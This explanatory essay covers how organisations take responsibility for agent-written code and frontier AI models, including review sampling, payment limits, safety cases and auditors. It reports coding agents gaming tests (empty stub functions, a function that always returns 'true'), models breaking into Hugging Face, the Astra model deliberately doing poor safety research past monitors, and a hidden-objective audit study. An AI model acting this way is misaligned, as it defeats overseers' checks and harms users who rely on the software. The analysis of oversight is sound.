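Sumner read the translation guide and a table of how long each piece of memory should last, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. He watched the agents' output for recurring faults. When he told them to get everything to compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He dealt with this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, not by repairing the functions by hand. The problem stopped within hours.

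The strongest evidence that the new version worked was Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million individual checks. The suite was written in a third language, so it could test the old and new programs the same way, and it existed before the agents wrote any Rust. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely puts the cost of the rewrite at $165,000 at public prices and thinks a project like this needs a very robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code well.

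The decision to adopt the code came quickly. heise's *AI Porting* reports that Sumner said on 5 May there was "a very high chance" of throwing it all out, and that it went into Bun's main version on 14 May. A day later, according to the blog post *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, someone reported that the code failed a check for undefined behavior, meaning operations whose results the language doesn't guarantee. An agent wrote the fix and Claude reviewed it. Anthropic's coding tool has used the new version since 17 June, and Willison (2026) wrote in July that hardly anyone had noticed. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* reports that the team has completed 11 rounds of AI security review since the merge.

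A quiet month with that many users is good evidence against common faults, but weaker against rare ones. Bun was also an unusually favorable case because the old program already showed what the new one should do, a reference that a team building something new doesn't have.

### Code that no person has to read

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built a new internal product that reached about a million lines of code in five months, all written by agents. Three engineers, later seven, directed the work. People may review a change but don't have to, and agents often merge their own changes after other agents have reviewed them.

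The agents copied patterns they found in the code, including bad ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The team then wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents check regularly for violations. Lopopolo argues that in such a project, correcting mistakes takes little effort, while waiting holds up a lot of work. That is reasonable for a tool used by a few hundred colleagues. He also admits that nobody knows how coherent the design of such a system will remain over several years.

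McCarthy's team at StrongDM, a security software company, forbids people to write or review code (*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, 2026). The team soon found its agents cheating on tests, for example by writing a function that always returned "true". It now uses scenarios, which describe what users should be able to do, and keeps most of them outside the codebase so the agents can't rewrite them to match their code. A language model judges what share of the scenario runs would satisfy a user. The team also built imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour.

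Keeping the scenarios away from the agents is a good idea, but McCarthy gives no figures for the software's size or defects, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works. If the agents misunderstand how Slack behaves, they may build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the imitation of Slack. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the two rules invert the way we assign responsibility for software, and that regulation isn't ready for this.

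In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) partly defends releasing code that nobody has read. He first asked how anyone could then know the code was correct, but he concedes that reading never caught every mistake either. He is right, though a reader might notice a function that nobody asked for, which tests usually miss. Lattner requires his staff to understand AI-written work as deeply as work they wrote by hand. Whether a company can follow this rule depends on how much its agents write.

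### Sixty thousand lines a week

Suppose agents maintain a payroll provider's software and change 60,000 lines a week, in 600 changes of about 100 lines each. That volume is plausible, since Lopopolo's team added an average of about 46,000 lines a week.

The best-known figure for reading speed comes from a 2006 study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco by SmartBear, a company that sells review software. It found that reviewers did best below about 300 lines an hour. At 300 lines an hour, 60,000 lines take 200 hours, so the company needs 20 reviewers working ten hours each to finish in a week. The developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues typically spent only three hours a week on review, and at that rate the company would need 67 reviewers.

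The payroll company has five people who know the system well enough. Together they can read 15,000 lines in their 50 hours, a quarter of what the agents write. It has five main options:

| Option | Who signs | What the signature states | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agents to 15,000 lines a week | The reviewer of each change | "I read this change and understood it." | Faults that careful readers miss |
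| Read only the high-risk parts | The reviewers, and the engineer who decided which parts are high-risk | "We understood these changes, and the rest of the code can't do serious harm." | Whether that engineer drew the line in the right place |
| Rely on contracts and proofs | The owner of each contract | "This contract covers what we need, and the checker accepted the proof." | Anything the contract leaves out |
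| Use AI reviewers and check samples | The manager who runs the process | "Serious faults are probably rarer than this figure." | Which changes are faulty, and faults the experts can't recognize |
| Limit what the system may do | The head of payroll | "Whatever the code does, it can't do more harm than this." | Harm within the limits |

Slowing the agents is the only option that lets every signature keep its traditional meaning, but it cuts output by three quarters. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because agents write a lot of unnecessary code. Carlini found that agents often rewrote functions the project already had, and assigned one agent to merge the duplicates.

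If the code for payments, taxes and permissions accounts for a fifth of the changes, reading only that code takes 40 hours a week. The rest of the code must then be unable to affect payments, and labeling folders doesn't ensure that. Lopopolo's team uses automatic checks that reject code if it reaches into parts of the system it shouldn't. Agents wrote those checks too, so the payroll company should treat its own checks as high-risk code and have a person read them. Even a good boundary will sometimes be wrong, as Meta's risk scores were for about 15% of serious incidents.

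Proofs could show that the company never pays out more than employers have deposited, whatever else the code does. But a program that deducted the wrong tax from everyone could still satisfy that contract. Bun's move to Rust was a modest version of this option, because Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors. The guarantee doesn't cover code marked "unsafe", and some of the faults Bun's reviewers found had passed the compiler.

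### What 300 clean changes prove

AI reviewers can read all 60,000 lines, but they share some of the authoring agents' blind spots, so the manager needs to know how often they approve bad changes. She can check them as she does automatic approvals, by having her experts review a random sample. A short calculation gives the 1% limit for 300 clean changes and the corresponding limits for other samples.

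Suppose a share p of the approved changes contain a serious fault. The chance that n randomly chosen changes are all clean is:

`(1 − p)^n`

If 1% of changes had a serious fault, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The chance would be even lower if the fault rate were higher, so the manager can be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 1%. For a clean sample, dividing 3 by the number of changes sampled gives approximately the same limit. If the experts find one serious fault among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

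This assumes that the experts would recognize every serious fault they saw. If they recognize only 80%, the limit is 1.25% instead of 1%, and if they recognize half, it is 2%. The manager can estimate this rate by planting faults. She should also make sure that the agents can't predict or influence which changes she picks.

A sample of 300 changes contains about 30,000 lines and takes 100 hours to read. The five reviewers spend 40 of their 50 hours each week on high-risk code. In eight of the remaining hours they can read 24 low-risk changes, so they reach 300 in about three months. In that time the agents make more than 6,000 low-risk changes, so about 60 of them could still contain a serious fault. If the company switches to a new model halfway through, the manager should start the count again, because the earlier results apply only to the old model.

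Sampling is too slow to establish that a fault is very rare. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the experts would need to review 3,000 changes without finding a fault, which would take 1,000 hours. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 10,000 hours, or nearly four years of all five reviewers' time. Sampling is therefore a sensible way to approve changes to a help page, but not code that could empty the payroll account.

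Limits on what the system may do are better suited to that danger. The company could put a small program between the agents' code and the bank. It would hold any payment to a new bank account, and any payment more than 20% above the employee's last one, until a person approved it. If the program were 500 lines long, an expert could read it in two hours. The agents should not have permission to change it. Romanchuk and Bondar's argument about the responsibility vacuum covers only decisions that are irreversible or costly to get wrong, so with limits like these in place, it no longer applies to many changes. The agents' code could still underpay 10,000 people by 5% without setting off either rule.

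The payroll company would do best to combine these methods, starting with the limits because they reduce the harm from faults that the other methods can miss. The manager could then sign a release with a statement such as "People read every change to the payment, tax and permission code. AI reviewers approved the rest, and our last 300 samples contained no serious fault. The payment limits are on, and we tested them on Tuesday." She could defend every sentence of this statement, though it claims much less than "I approve this code".

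### Approving an AI model

The payroll manager can at least divide her system into parts. People can read the program that trains an AI model, but training produces billions of numbers with no specification for what each one should do, so nobody can take responsibility for a part and check it against its requirements. An approver has to rely on tests of how the whole model behaves and on limits around it.

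*Managing frontier AI risk* describes OpenAI's process in late 2026, which divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and public release, with a review before each move to the next stage. During research, the model trains without live internet access, and a central system can stop its output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before and during use by staff, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. For public release, OpenAI adds protections against malicious users.

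Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide whether to accept its advice, and a board committee oversees their decision. If a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development.

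That second rule has become more important. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for stricter controls: its models had broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

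### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges as models improve.

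In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments for an AI model's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it wouldn't try, or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe. For a training run, OpenAI could use the second kind and argue that the model can't do serious damage outside the company because its computers have no live internet connection and staff can stop it quickly. The evidence would include attempts to break out and drills of the emergency stop.

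A reader can question each step of such an argument. The 35 seconds, for example, start when somebody gives the order, so the reader should ask how long the company would take to notice a breach. The claim that the model wouldn't try to do harm is harder to check, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed Astra's deliberately poor work on safety research.

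Sampling helps less with a model's answers than it does with code. Automatic graders can check millions of answers, so the sample can be large enough, but it also has to resemble the requests the model will face. Attackers' requests aren't random, because attackers keep trying until they find one that works.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was less than two years old. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They left many hazards unresolved and misjudged the one that probably caused the fire. An outside company meant to give independent advice had supported the sign-off without reading the reports.

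### The accord's auditors

More AI developers will soon have outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

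Parts of this system resemble aviation oversight. Reviews at several stages let a company stop a bad project early, much as the FAA's audits do. When a failure could do more harm, the High and Critical levels require more safeguards, just as DO-178C's levels require more evidence. The internal safety teams have the same conflict of interest as Boeing's unit.

The biggest difference is that a regulator must approve an aircraft before it carries passengers, while no US regulator has to approve an AI model before its release. OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety group's advice and release a model anyway, although they may have to answer for it afterwards. Model developers also have no counterpart to DO-178C's 71 objectives, which let an outsider see what a company has left undone.

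Laws in California and the European Union require some risk assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with these laws, applies to models the company has released externally, but only in some cases to models its staff use internally. Aviation rules, by contrast, cover test flights as well as passenger flights, and the Hugging Face incident happened during a test.

The auditors could make up for some of this if they could do more than read the company's documents. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. An auditor should therefore insist on similar access before accepting the job, and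 should test some models separately from the company's safety team so the two can compare findings. The contract should also say who will see the report if the auditor thinks a model isn't ready, because a company that can keep such a report to itself can still release the model without explaining why.
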